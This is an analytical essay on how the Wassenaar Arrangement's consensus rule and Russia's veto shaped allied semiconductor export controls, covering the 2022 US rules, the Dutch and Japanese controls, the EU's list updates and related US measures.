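# The Wassenaar Arrangement's consensus rule and the case for a new allied regime for chip export controls

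## How the Wassenaar Arrangement makes decisions

An export control is a rule that requires a firm to obtain a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since 2022 the United States has used such rules to restrict China's access to advanced computer chips and to semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME), the machines that make chips. A chip control works only if every country able to supply the product applies it. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey 2023), a report for the US Congress, gives two reasons for governments to coordinate: a buyer with another supplier loses little, and exporters in a country that acts alone lose business to foreign competitors. Something like this happened in the 1990s, when China launched Project 909, a programme to develop chips at home. Japanese, Dutch and German manufacturers sold China sensitive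 chipmaking equipment before US regulators had finished discussing American firms' licence applications, according to *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary, standing body in which governments agree on a general list of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It began work in 1996 and has a small secretariat in Vienna. Its *About Us* page lists 42 participating states, including the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, India and Russia, but not China. They take all decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Three other regimes keep lists for nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological technology. Specialists usually reserve the word "multilateral" for controls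 from these four regimes, and call controls coordinated by a smaller, chosen group of states "plurilateral".

### Forms of export control

List-based controls require a licence for items defined by their technical features, such as chips above a certain performance level. Wassenaar's main product is such a list. It covers more than 1,000 dual-use items in nine categories, including electronics and computers, according to a chapter by the Wassenaar secretariat. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, keeps a national list that draws heavily on the four regimes but also includes purely American entries.

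End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with an item, so they can apply to goods that are not on any list. Traditionally, they concern weapons of mass destruction. For example, a US exporter needs a licence for almost anything that might go into such a weapon. Wassenaar members have agreed on a similar catch-all for unlisted dual-use items, but it covers only military uses in countries under an arms embargo.

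End-user controls depend on who receives the item. The best-known example is the US Entity List, which names companies, institutions and people, including the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a 2025 survey of national export control laws, notes that the multilateral regimes have no equivalent.

Extraterritorial controls apply to goods that foreign firms make abroad. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), the United States claims authority over certain foreign-made items if their makers used US technology or software. BIS applied the rule to Huawei in 2020, after the company had been getting around earlier restrictions by ordering chips from overseas factories that used American equipment. Because virtually every maker of advanced chips uses some American equipment, the FDPR let the United States restrict sales from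 Taiwan, South Korea and Japan without waiting for their governments to act.

### From COCOM to Wassenaar

Wassenaar's rules are easiest to understand as a reaction to its predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). From 1950 the United States and its allies used COCOM to coordinate their controls on exports to the Soviet Union, China and other communist states. It eventually had 17 members: most of NATO, plus Japan and Australia. COCOM had no treaty and never published its lists, and its members kept its existence secret for the first three years. Secrecy helped European governments whose voters might not have accepted an open embargo.

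All COCOM members had to agree before a list could change, and Wassenaar inherited that rule. But COCOM also had a more intrusive requirement. A member that wanted to sell certain highly controlled goods to a communist country had to ask the others for a "general exception", and any one of them could veto the sale. Casey notes that the United States both applied for the most exceptions and blocked the most, "a fact which was not lost on its partners".

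Even so, the members often disagreed. American officials repeatedly favoured a near-total embargo, while Western Europe, which traded more with the East, wanted controls only on goods with a clear military purpose. A common adversary held the system together, but when the Soviet Union collapsed, many allies came to see COCOM as an obstacle to bringing Russia into the world economy. The members agreed in November 1993 to dissolve it and closed it on 31 March 1994.

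Russia joined the talks on a successor in September 1995, together with the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, so it helped settle the founding text, the Initial Elements, which appears in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015). The negotiations were an early example of how requiring consensus can delay decisions. The first plenary, in April 1996, broke off with some issues unresolved, and the 33 founding states did not adopt the document until July.

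The Initial Elements drop both of COCOM's distinctive features. Wassenaar "will not be directed against any state or group of states", and its members have no say over one another's sales. The neutrality had limits in practice. Lynn Davis, then the US under secretary of state responsible for arms control, said that all the participating countries had national policies against transferring arms and sensitive military technology to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, and that Washington had insisted on this. But these policies ran alongside the Arrangement and concerned states outside it on which the founders already agreed, and nothing comparable existed for China.

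### How an item gets onto the list

A change to the list starts with a proposal from one or more governments. France and Britain, for example, negotiated the 2013 entries on intrusion software (tools for breaking into computers) and systems for monitoring internet traffic. Proposals go to the Experts Group, where national specialists work on the technical wording during the year. Thresholds must be set precisely, low enough to cover the product that worried the proposer but high enough to exclude ordinary commercial goods.

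The Experts Group then makes a recommendation to the Plenary, the decision-making body, in which all 42 states sit. The Plenary normally meets once a year, in December. Members can reach consensus without actively voting for a proposal, as long as none of them objects. In 2004, for example, they amended an appendix to the Initial Elements by a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a member objects before a deadline.

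A decision in December binds governments politically but changes no law, so each government still has to write the new entry into its own regulations. In the European Union, the Commission does this for all member states through a delegated regulation that amends the list annexed to the EU's Dual-Use Regulation. Baker McKenzie's *The EU Commission’s delegated Regulation updating Annex I* describes the last step, a two-month period in which the Council and the European Parliament may object.

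In the most recent round, the EU took more than eleven months after the Wassenaar plenary to bring its updated control list into force. The plenary chair issued the closing statement on 4 December 2025 (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2025). The Commission announced the matching EU update on 14 September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The EU published the update in its Official Journal on 19 November, and the new list took effect the next day, according to AEB's guide for exporters, *Check your material master*.

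Members can take years to implement a control they have agreed to. After the 2013 decision on intrusion software, BIS did not propose a US rule until May 2015. The proposal raised concern that the entry would cripple legitimate security research, and the US government sought to renegotiate the language in Vienna in 2016 and 2017. The final US rule came out in October 2021, almost eight years after the plenary. The delay came from the United States, which had agreed to the entry, and involved no veto.

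According to CSIS, adding an item can take up to three years "even under favorable circumstances". The meeting calendar largely explains this. A proposal needs at least one round of expert talks before a December meeting. If one delegation wants different wording, the next regular opportunity comes twelve months later, and changing national or EU law can then take most of another year. A cancelled meeting also delays changes by a year. In 2020 the pandemic led members to cancel all their planned meetings, and the 2019 lists stayed in force, according to the *Wassenaar Arrangement* profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit.

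### Blocking an entry and licensing a sale

Every member must accept a change to the list, so any one of them can block it. But each government decides for itself whether to allow a particular export, because the Initial Elements make the decision to allow or refuse a transfer the "sole responsibility" of each state.

If a lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on silicon, is on the list, the Dutch government must require a licence to export it, but it decides for itself whether to grant one to a particular customer. Neither Russia nor the United States can stop the sale, whereas COCOM's members would have had a vote. The Netherlands may approve the sale even if another member has already refused an essentially identical one. If that refusal fell within the past three years and the item is on one of the two "sensitive" sub-lists, the Netherlands must tell the other members of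 its approval, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60.

Now suppose that the machine is not on the list because one member objected. The objection blocks only the common entry, so the Dutch government can still control the machine under Dutch law, if that law allows. The lack of a common entry can still do damage, because many governments base their national lists on those of the regimes, and a common entry gives each government some assurance that its neighbours face the same requirement.

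The Initial Elements require consensus for "all decisions", so any member can veto a revision to the control list, although even a specialist source such as NTI describes the absence of such a veto as one of the differences between Wassenaar and COCOM. Members did give up the veto over each other's exports in 1996. They also kept a good deal of freedom in how they treat the agreed list. A footnote to the Initial Elements records that Russia and Ukraine regard it as a "reference list" to help in selecting goods.

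The consensus rule also protects existing entries. Members must agree unanimously to delete or loosen an entry, just as they must to add one, so a deadlock leaves the list unchanged. That is tolerable for older technologies, but an unchanged list becomes less useful for controlling chips every year, because the dangerous product may be one that did not exist two years ago.

The other members also cannot remove a state that obstructs them. The Initial Elements require consensus to admit a new participant and contain no procedure for expelling one. Creating such a procedure would require consensus, so the state in question could block it. In CSIS's *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!*, William Reinsch, a former Commerce Department official, expects that other members would also oppose Russia's expulsion, leaving "Wassenaar minus three or four rather than minus one".

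### The US rules of 7 October 2022

On 7 October 2022 BIS announced controls that combined all the forms described above. It created four new entries on the US list for high-performance chips and for related manufacturing equipment and software, and it required a licence to sell high-end AI chips to any entity operating in China. It also introduced an end-use control on items for making advanced chips there, which covered logic chips (which do the computing) at 16 nanometres or below, DRAM (a computer's working memory) at 18 nanometres or below, and NAND (which stores data) with 128 layers or more. The nanometre figure labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller means more advanced. US citizens and companies also needed a licence to support such production in China, even if no American goods were involved, and BIS used the FDPR to reach equipment that Chinese firms had been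 getting through foreign intermediaries.

The purpose had also changed. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors was no longer enough. He said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

Very little of this fitted the Arrangement. The new list entries came closest, since Wassenaar already has categories for electronics and computers, and the United States could in principle have proposed the entries in Vienna. Members could not have adopted a restriction on one country as a common rule. CSIS goes further and reads the clause on not targeting states as a prohibition on controls aimed at an individual country. That seems too strong for national measures, because a member remains free to refuse every licence for a listed item bound for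 China. But each of the other 41 members would have to decide separately to do the same, and none would be obliged to.

The end-use control was an even worse match for Wassenaar. It applied to chip factories whatever their customers, whereas the Initial Elements commit members not to impede "bona fide civil transactions" and Wassenaar's own catch-all covers only military uses in embargoed countries. Wassenaar was also too slow. BIS had to widen its rules in October 2023, after the American chip designer Nvidia had gone on selling Chinese customers slightly slower chips that, in the bureau's view, were almost as useful for training AI models. It changed its definition of an advanced chip again in December 2024 and in January 2025. Wassenaar can take three years to agree on one entry, and at that pace its members would still have been negotiating the first version.

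In October 2022, any new entry on the Wassenaar Arrangement's common control lists would have required the consent of Russia, which had invaded Ukraine eight months earlier. Even a unanimous decision would have left gaps among the suppliers, because Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have significant chip industries but are not members.

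## What Russia's veto blocked and what it did not

In early 2023, Gregory Allen and Emily Benson wrote in CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* that Russia "has made clear that it will veto any proposed reforms" to the Wassenaar list. Two years later, Allen and Isaac Goldston made a narrower claim in CSIS's survey of allied export control laws, that consensus is "unfeasible" on issues with geopolitical implications while Russia is a member. The narrower claim fits the record much better, because the list kept changing after 2022, but it leaves open how much of the chip problem Russia caused.

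### The evidence of blocking

A July 2026 report by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, notes that Wassenaar's deliberations are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot look up who objected to what and have to rely on later accounts from officials and researchers. Most of the available accounts come from Europe.

The main official text is the European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024), which says "it is reported" that Russia had blocked important controls on emerging technologies in Wassenaar. It cites US Senate testimony by Kevin Wolf, a former American export control official. For the broader claim that Russia was hampering three of the four regimes, it also cites a 2023 paper from SWP, a German foreign policy institute, which describes a "freeze" of the Arrangement. This is thin sourcing for events that 26 of the EU's 27 governments witnessed as members, and confidentiality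 may be the reason.

Later in the White Paper, the Commission dropped this hedge and proposed adding to the EU list items that EU states had supported but the regimes had failed to adopt because of "blockage by certain members, in particular Russia". It did not say which items. In May 2024 Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, referred to controls "agreed at multilateral level but where formal adoption is blocked by Russia", according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). His wording implies that all the members except Russia had accepted these controls. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2026 yearbook, similarly says that several additions to the list failed "due to a Russian veto".

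The EU control list of September 2025 is the best clue to what those additions were, because the Commission used it to bring in controls that had stalled in Vienna. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) lists the new categories, drawing on a European Parliament research briefing. They include quantum computers, semiconductor manufacturing and testing equipment, advanced computing chips, high-temperature coatings, additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) machines and peptide synthesisers.

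Russia cannot have vetoed everything in that update. *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025), from the University of Liège's European Studies Unit, explains that part of it carried out decisions the regimes had taken in 2024. Peptide synthesisers, for example, appear to fall under the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological technology and does not include Russia.

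The EEAS reports that the Commission took over entries from national lists, which several member states had written for technologies "blocked in the international regimes". Spain listed quantum computing and additive manufacturing in May 2023, the Netherlands added chipmaking equipment in June, and Finland consulted on integrated circuits, quantum computers and additive manufacturing in November. So Russia probably blocked entries on quantum computers, some chips and chipmaking tools, and some printing machines. But the European Commission says that national lists built on discussions in the regimes only "in some cases", and the Dutch list also followed talks with other partners. The evidence does not show that any government formally proposed the American controls of October 2022 in Vienna, so Russia may never have had the chance to veto them.

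Russia was not the only cause of delay. *A new configuration of strategic trade control regimes* (2024), from the University of Liège's European Studies Unit, summarises a discussion among officials, academics and industry specialists in Belgium in October 2023. It calls Russian obstruction, which it interprets as a response to sanctions, "one of the reasons" for the lack of new controls. Another reason was technical, as the experts had trouble finishing their work on quantum computing and struggled to define what to control in surveillance technology.

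The technical explanation has weakened since then. At least seven EU countries wrote national controls on emerging technologies, although Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* notes that these could differ in wording and coverage. By May 2025, all 27 member states had accepted a common set of additional items.

### What the plenaries agreed

The members amended the list in every year from 2022 to 2025, and Russia had to go along each time.

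The Wassenaar Arrangement's members met on 30 November and 1 December 2022, nine months after the invasion and for the first time since 2019. According to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), they adopted new controls on supersonic flight technology and on a type of electric motor for submarines. They also updated entries on high-performance computers, lasers and equipment for jamming satellite navigation. Only a few months later, Allen and Benson published their claim that Russia would veto any reform.

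Members agreed the changes most relevant to the chip industry at the plenary of 30 November 2023. They adopted new controls on equipment for producing "certain electronic components" and updated those on high-performance electronics, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023). In December 2024 they added sub-orbital spacecraft to the munitions list, and technology for making the metal powders used in advanced 3D printing to the dual-use list. They also clarified an entry on coated substrates for semiconductor manufacturing, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024).

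The 2025 changes were more modest. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), dated 4 December, lists no new controls. Members updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed survey equipment and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The EEAS adds that they loosened the control on rechargeable batteries by raising the energy density at which a licence is required. Most of these changes were maintenance, although one such year may mean little.

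The EU's list update of September 2026 carried out Wassenaar decisions from 2025 together with "additional commitments" that EU states had accepted within the Arrangement, according to The Brussels Times. The new entry on ceramic composites matches a subject in the chair's statement, but the statement does not mention the subjects of the new entries on advanced computing chips, equipment for inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, and machines for cleaning single wafers. These entries probably belong to the additional commitments, meaning controls that the EU states wanted and the Plenary had not adopted. This inference is not conclusive, because the chairs' statements are selective, and the 2025 statement, for instance, omits the battery change.

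Members could agree to correct entries, adjust thresholds, drop obsolete items and add some new controls, several of them plainly military. But they could not agree on controls for a group of emerging technologies that included advanced chips and some of the tools for making them. Whether a change passed depended more on what it would affect than on whether it was new. This record may understate Russia's influence, because a government that expects a veto may not propose a change at all.

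Wassenaar has also held up better than two other regimes to which Russia belongs. The EEAS reports that the Missile Technology Control Regime held no plenary in 2025 because members could not agree on a chair. The Nuclear Suppliers Group met but again failed to agree on a public statement. Wassenaar kept meeting and rotating its posts. In August 2026 the head of its secretariat was still telling other governments that the lists were "updated annually" (Molnár, 2026, *General Debate Statement*). The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, under a South Korean chair, and no outcome was public by 5 December.

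### One constant in the lithography entry

The entry for lithography machines shows how much can depend on a small technical change. As CSIS explains, the list caught a machine if its light had a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres (nm), or if it could print a "minimum resolvable feature" of 45 nm or less. The list prescribes a formula for the second test:

feature size = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

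The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle, and a wider cone prints finer detail. K reflects how close to the optical limit a chipmaker can work, and the list sets it at 0.35. The table compares the results with those for K = 0.25, which the United States later adopted in its own rules.

| Machine | Wavelength | Aperture | Feature size, K = 0.35 | Feature size, K = 0.25 |
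|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 14 nm | 10 nm |
| Deep ultraviolet, immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 50 nm | 36 nm |
| Deep ultraviolet, dry | 193 nm | 1.00 (the upper limit in air) | 68 nm | 48 nm |

Both tests cover EUV machines, but neither covers immersion machines, which have a layer of water between the lens and the silicon. An immersion machine uses light of exactly 193 nm, which puts it outside the first test, and its score of 50 nm puts it outside the second. No water-based machine could reach 45 nm with K at 0.35, because it would need an aperture of 1.50 and water limits the aperture to about 1.44.

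With K at 0.25, the theoretical minimum for a single exposure, the same machine scores 36 nm and falls below the threshold, while every dry machine stays above it. The new constant therefore separates immersion tools from dry ones. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, had already recommended in 2021 that the Netherlands and Japan deny China both EUV and immersion machines.

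Neither value accounts for multiple patterning, in which a chipmaker prints a dense pattern in several passes. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, argued that with this technique even dry machines and some older types could print features below 45 nm. Allen and Benson replied that it would be extremely difficult to make competitive advanced chips with such equipment alone.

Under the old formula, the Dutch government's Wassenaar obligations gave it authority to restrict only EUV machines, and it had already stopped licensing EUV scanners for China in 2019. It needed another legal basis to restrict other machines.

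Changing K from 0.35 to 0.25 would be no bigger a change to the text than the 2025 revision of the laser thresholds, but its commercial effect would be far larger. Dutch and Japanese firms held more than 99 per cent of the world market for the main types of lithography machine in 2019, so a common control would have fallen almost entirely on those two countries. Russia could have blocked the change, but so could the Netherlands or Japan, and neither had agreed to restrict immersion machines before January 2023.

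### What would remain if Russia left

Russia's departure would probably help most with the items the EU has since listed on its own. The 26 EU states in Wassenaar already accept them, and if Dombrovskis was right that these controls were "agreed at multilateral level", the other members do too. The veto therefore looks like the decisive obstacle to controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking tools.

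The remaining 41 members seem less likely to have adopted the American policy on China. William Reinsch, who ran US export controls at the time, told the Senate in April 2000 that the most advanced economies in Wassenaar regarded China as "an important market, not a threat", according to a 2026 report by the South China Morning Post. European views have hardened since, but SWP found in 2023 that EU policymakers still hesitated to extend the kind of technology controls they had imposed on Russia, an "exceptional" case, to other countries. The Netherlands, Germany and India could each have blocked a proposal.

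Majority voting would remove that problem, and some of the specialists who met in Belgium thought it the most desirable reform. Others doubted it could work in a voluntary body, because governments might not comply with decisions a majority imposed on them. According to the University of Liège's European Studies Unit, they also saw little chance of getting it, because the change would itself need unanimity.

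The slow procedure would also remain. The 2022 plenary opened less than eight weeks after the American rules of 7 October, too soon for the expert talks that a new entry requires. The next plenary was on 30 November 2023, three months after the Dutch licensing rule for chipmaking equipment took effect. A year's delay mattered because, according to CSIS, Chinese chip companies were buying equipment as fast as they could in anticipation of further controls.

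The clause against targeting any state would also remain without Russia's veto, but it is less of an obstacle than the schedule for changing the lists, since each member could still refuse licences for China. American policy went beyond the end-use control and drew distinctions that a common list entry cannot reproduce, because the entry describes technical features and not who owns a factory. Under the October 2022 rules, orders of advanced equipment for Chinese-owned factories in China faced a presumption of denial, while officials reviewed orders for factories owned by companies from trusted countries case by case.

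The absence of important producers from the Arrangement hardly matters for lithography, because both dominant supplier countries are members. SMEE, China's leading lithography company, was more than fifteen years behind their companies in 2023. The absence matters a great deal for making the most advanced chips, because Taiwan is not a member and Russia's departure would not change that. The United States dealt with Taiwan separately, and Taiwan's government said publicly that it would support enforcement of the FDPR.

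Losing Russia would also have a drawback. SWP points out that Wassenaar's broad membership, which includes Russia, leaves fewer suppliers outside the controls. That argument is stronger for aerospace or weapons technology than for chipmaking tools, because Russia is not a major supplier of those tools.

China is the other large non-member, and Wassenaar's thirtieth anniversary in 2026 prompted speculation that it might join. A diplomatic source in Vienna told the South China Morning Post that China had "never actually applied". China and Wassenaar held five rounds of talks in the 2000s, the last in 2008, and China still attends briefings for non-members. It has also borrowed from the Wassenaar list for some of its own controls, including those on drones.

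An application from China would need the consent of all 42 members, so the United States or Japan could block it, just as Russia can now block new entries on the control list. If admitted, China could veto every later proposal on chips. It also has some influence as a non-member. Members consider whether an item is available from non-members when they decide what to control, so the more advanced equipment China can make for itself, the weaker the case for keeping that equipment on the list.

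China's foreign ministry has complained that "certain countries" are trying to turn the existing regimes into a new COCOM, and it cites Wassenaar's promise not to target any state. China applied to join the missile regime in 2004 and the members did not admit it, which may also discourage it from applying to Wassenaar.

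## How allies adopted chip controls without consensus

### Three meanings of "Wassenaar minus one"

"Wassenaar minus one" is the idea that willing members adopt the same controls without Russia, inside or outside the Arrangement. People use the phrase for three plans. Some mean expelling Russia, for which the members have no procedure. Others mean founding a new body without Russia. The third and most modest plan leaves the Arrangement unchanged, and governments that support a blocked proposal adopt matching controls in their national laws. Allen and Goldston use the phrase in this last sense in their survey for CSIS, to describe an informal effort to harmonise controls on items missing from the multilateral lists.

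In January 2024, American and EU officials discussed excluding Russia or carrying on without it but reached no conclusion, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. European industry was divided too. VDMA, which represents machine builders, wanted members to implement the proposals they had already discussed in Vienna, whatever Russia did. Two Swedish trade associations preferred a separate EU regime.

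The only step governments have taken on a large scale is copying controls into national law. For chipmaking equipment, this began a year before those talks, when three governments reached an understanding.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023

Dutch and Japanese companies could weaken the American rules of October 2022 by "backfilling", or selling China the kinds of equipment that American firms no longer could. Allen and Benson estimated that China would probably need decades to replace this equipment alone, but might need only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The United States therefore wanted both governments to stop their companies from backfilling. It also wanted them to block sales to China of advanced lithography machines, a market that American companies do not dominate.

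In late January 2023 it obtained both promises, according to people familiar with the deal who spoke to CSIS. Some officials preferred to call the deal an "understanding" because details remained open. The governments kept the terms secret, probably to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation, and two years later Allen and Goldston still called it a "reported" deal. Outsiders have had to infer its terms mainly from the regulations that followed.

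In July 2023, Japan began requiring licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment, using its 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. The Netherlands issued its regulation on advanced production equipment in June 2023 and enforced it from September. It added less advanced deep ultraviolet lithography machines in September 2024 and some measurement and testing equipment in April 2025.

The Dutch government chose Article 9 of the EU dual-use regulation as the basis for its controls. Article 9 allows national controls on unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. Allen and Benson had expected the Dutch to rely on Article 4, which lets a member state require a licence for unlisted goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. American officials had repeatedly stressed that China used supercomputers to develop such weapons,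 and Allen and Benson thought they did so partly to remind the Dutch of Article 4.

Article 4 controls apply based on what a buyer may do with the goods, so using them would have required the Dutch government to connect its restrictions to Chinese weapons programmes. An Article 9 list only has to describe the goods. Unless an entry provides otherwise, it covers exports to every destination outside the EU, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains. The Netherlands could therefore restrict the machines without naming China, and its trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, described Dutch policy in April 2023 as "country-neutral".

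The Netherlands and Japan had announced their plans by March 2023, which gave Chinese chipmakers several months to buy ahead of the controls. According to a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of the 2023 imports came from the Netherlands and Japan. The figures include older equipment that the new rules did not cover, so they overstate the stockpiling of restricted machines. Russia played no part in the delay, since both countries were acting under laws they already had. Allen and Goldston leave open whether the cause was poor American diplomacy or a lack of political will among the allies.

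The understanding did not settle how far the controls should go, either. In October 2023 the United States unilaterally extended its rules to two older generations of lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, according to WorldECR. The Dutch government extended its licensing to less advanced machines eleven months later.

### Matching national lists

In 2024, a larger group of countries adopted controls on much the same technologies. France listed quantum computers and advanced semiconductors in February. Britain followed in March, Canada in June and Italy in July. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan announced or introduced new controls between 6 and 8 September, and Norway did so in October.

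The governments had plainly coordinated. The UK government (2024) told Parliament that Britain, "along with a number of other like-minded countries", had committed to the new controls. The British entries covered semiconductor technologies, quantum technologies and additive manufacturing. Mondaq's legal commentary *The UK continues to expand its controls on emerging technologies* refers to a "Wassenaar Minus One" group as one format for such cooperation. Some list changes that year were not part of this effort, such as the EU's September 2024 update, which carried out decisions the four regimes had made in 2023.

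On 6 September 2024 BIS added an incentive for other countries to adopt equivalent controls. It created a licence exception that lets exporters ship 24 technologies to countries with such controls without applying for a licence each time. Eleven countries qualified at first (Japan, Australia and nine in Europe), though not all of them for every technology. South Korea, one of the world's leading chipmakers, was not among them.

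The exception gives governments a commercial reason to match American controls, and it doesn't require consensus among Wassenaar members. But it is an American regulation, so BIS judges whose controls are equivalent, and partner governments can influence that judgement only by persuading the US government.

### How the EU turned blocked proposals into law

National lists cause a problem inside the EU because goods move freely between member states. Dombrovskis warned that a company could send an item from a country that controls it to one that does not, and export it from there. Article 10 of the dual-use regulation partly remedies this by letting a member state require licences for items on another member's national list. The European Commission compiles and publishes these lists for that purpose, but governments do not have to use them.

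The Commission could not write its own uniform list. WorldECR reports that the EU has no power to adopt common controls independently of the regimes, except on cyber-surveillance tools, because the member states, not the Commission, hold the seats in bodies such as Wassenaar. In May 2024 EU ministers considered a new law to get around this problem. Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list* explains that the Commission had already identified another option in its White Paper, and it chose that option.

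The method depends on the wording of Article 17(1) of the regulation, which allows the Commission to amend the EU list in line with commitments that member states "have accepted as members" of the regimes. The article does not expressly require the regime itself to have adopted those commitments. So if all the member states accept a control that Russia has blocked, the Commission can treat their acceptance as the commitment it needs to amend the list.

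On 23 May 2025 the EU member states notified the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission consulted national experts in June and adopted the new list on 8 September. In the memorandum attached to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the Commission maintains that its powers extend to commitments that states have made as Wassenaar members but that the Arrangement has not yet added to its list. The EU list took effect on 15 November.

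This interpretation is somewhat strained. A state arguably accepts a commitment "as a member" only when the body it belongs to adopts it, and one of the 27 EU states is not in Wassenaar. The EU institutions have still accepted the interpretation. In its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (July 2026), the European Commission listed such commitments among its uses of its delegated powers and asked for those powers to continue for another five years.

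The update that took effect on 20 November 2026 used the same method. Besides the chips and the mask-inspection and cleaning equipment, it added machines that deposit molybdenum and ruthenium, two metals used in chipmaking, according to AEB. The new chipmaking entries are listed under 3B501. Britain introduced its own "500 series" for emerging technologies in November 2025, partly to align with the EU, according to Global Sanctions' *UK amends export control regulations* (2025). Britain scheduled its next update, which covers chipmaking equipment and advanced computing, among other things, for 1 December 2026. The government attributes that update to "wider international commitments" in a notice reposted by Mr. Sanctions as *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

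The EU went from the member states' notification to binding law in less than six months, far less time than a Wassenaar entry can take. But counting from Spain's national list of May 2023, the process took two and a half years. It also relied on the agreement of all 27 governments, any of which could presumably have withheld it. And because the Commission can act only on commitments linked to a regime, the EU needs Wassenaar to continue, even while it works around the Arrangement's decisions.

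### The trade agreement with Taiwan

Taiwan belongs to none of the four regimes, although it copies their lists into its law. The United States has sought its cooperation on export controls through a trade deal. Under a January 2026 memorandum and an agreement signed that February, the United States cut its "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 per cent. Taiwan promised to lower its trade barriers, and Taiwanese companies pledged to invest at least $250 billion.

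The agreement also has provisions on aligning export controls, but Yee (2026), in *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle*, treats the meaning of "alignment" as an open question. American policy has also been unclear. After chips made by Taiwan's TSMC reached Huawei, BIS adopted a rule in January 2025 requiring chip factories to check their customers more carefully. In August 2026 the chairman of a House committee on China was still pressing BIS to clarify that the rule remained in force.

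Such a deal can bring in a supplier that is not a Wassenaar member. It also ties export controls to tariffs, so a later trade dispute could disrupt both.

### American rules that reach abroad

The United States has used penalties as well as persuasion. The licence exception rewarded governments for matching American rules, but in December 2024 BIS penalised companies in a country that had not matched them. It extended the FDPR to foreign-made chipmaking equipment that contains any American-origin chip, and its definition of such chips includes any made with American machines, which covers practically every chip in the world. The rule restricted sales of equipment and high-bandwidth memory (fast memory for AI processors) even from South Korea, with the prospect of an exemption if Seoul adopted equivalent controls.

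American policy can also change quickly. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into tiers. Two vice-presidents of the European Commission objected, arguing that it was in America's own interest to let the EU buy such chips without limits. By May BIS had announced it would not enforce the rule.

A Chinese company that could not buy advanced AI chips could still rent time on them in a data centre in another country. A list of controlled goods could not prevent this by itself, because no chip would enter China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) requires a licence to supply such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau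 or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule treats a subsidiary elsewhere the same way if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 of them. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that operators may have to add up the computing power of linked sites.

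The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, though it exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. BIS included Singapore even though the country has long had controls similar to Wassenaar's, so it evidently did not regard a matching list as enough. BIS has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system.

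The rule took effect on 19 November, the day it was published. BIS is accepting comments until January 2027, so other governments can respond only after the rule is already in force.

### What matching lists leave uncovered

Even when allies list the same machine as the United States, their controls are usually weaker. The table compares the main powers as CSIS described them in March 2025.

| Type of control | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
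|---|---|---|---|
| List entries beyond the four regimes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign-made goods | FDPR | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Named buyers | Entity List, including Chinese chip firms | None, apart from EU sanctions | Only for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| End use in advanced chip production | Yes, for China | No | No |
| Help from citizens and firms for advanced chip production in China | Licence required | Not covered | Not covered |
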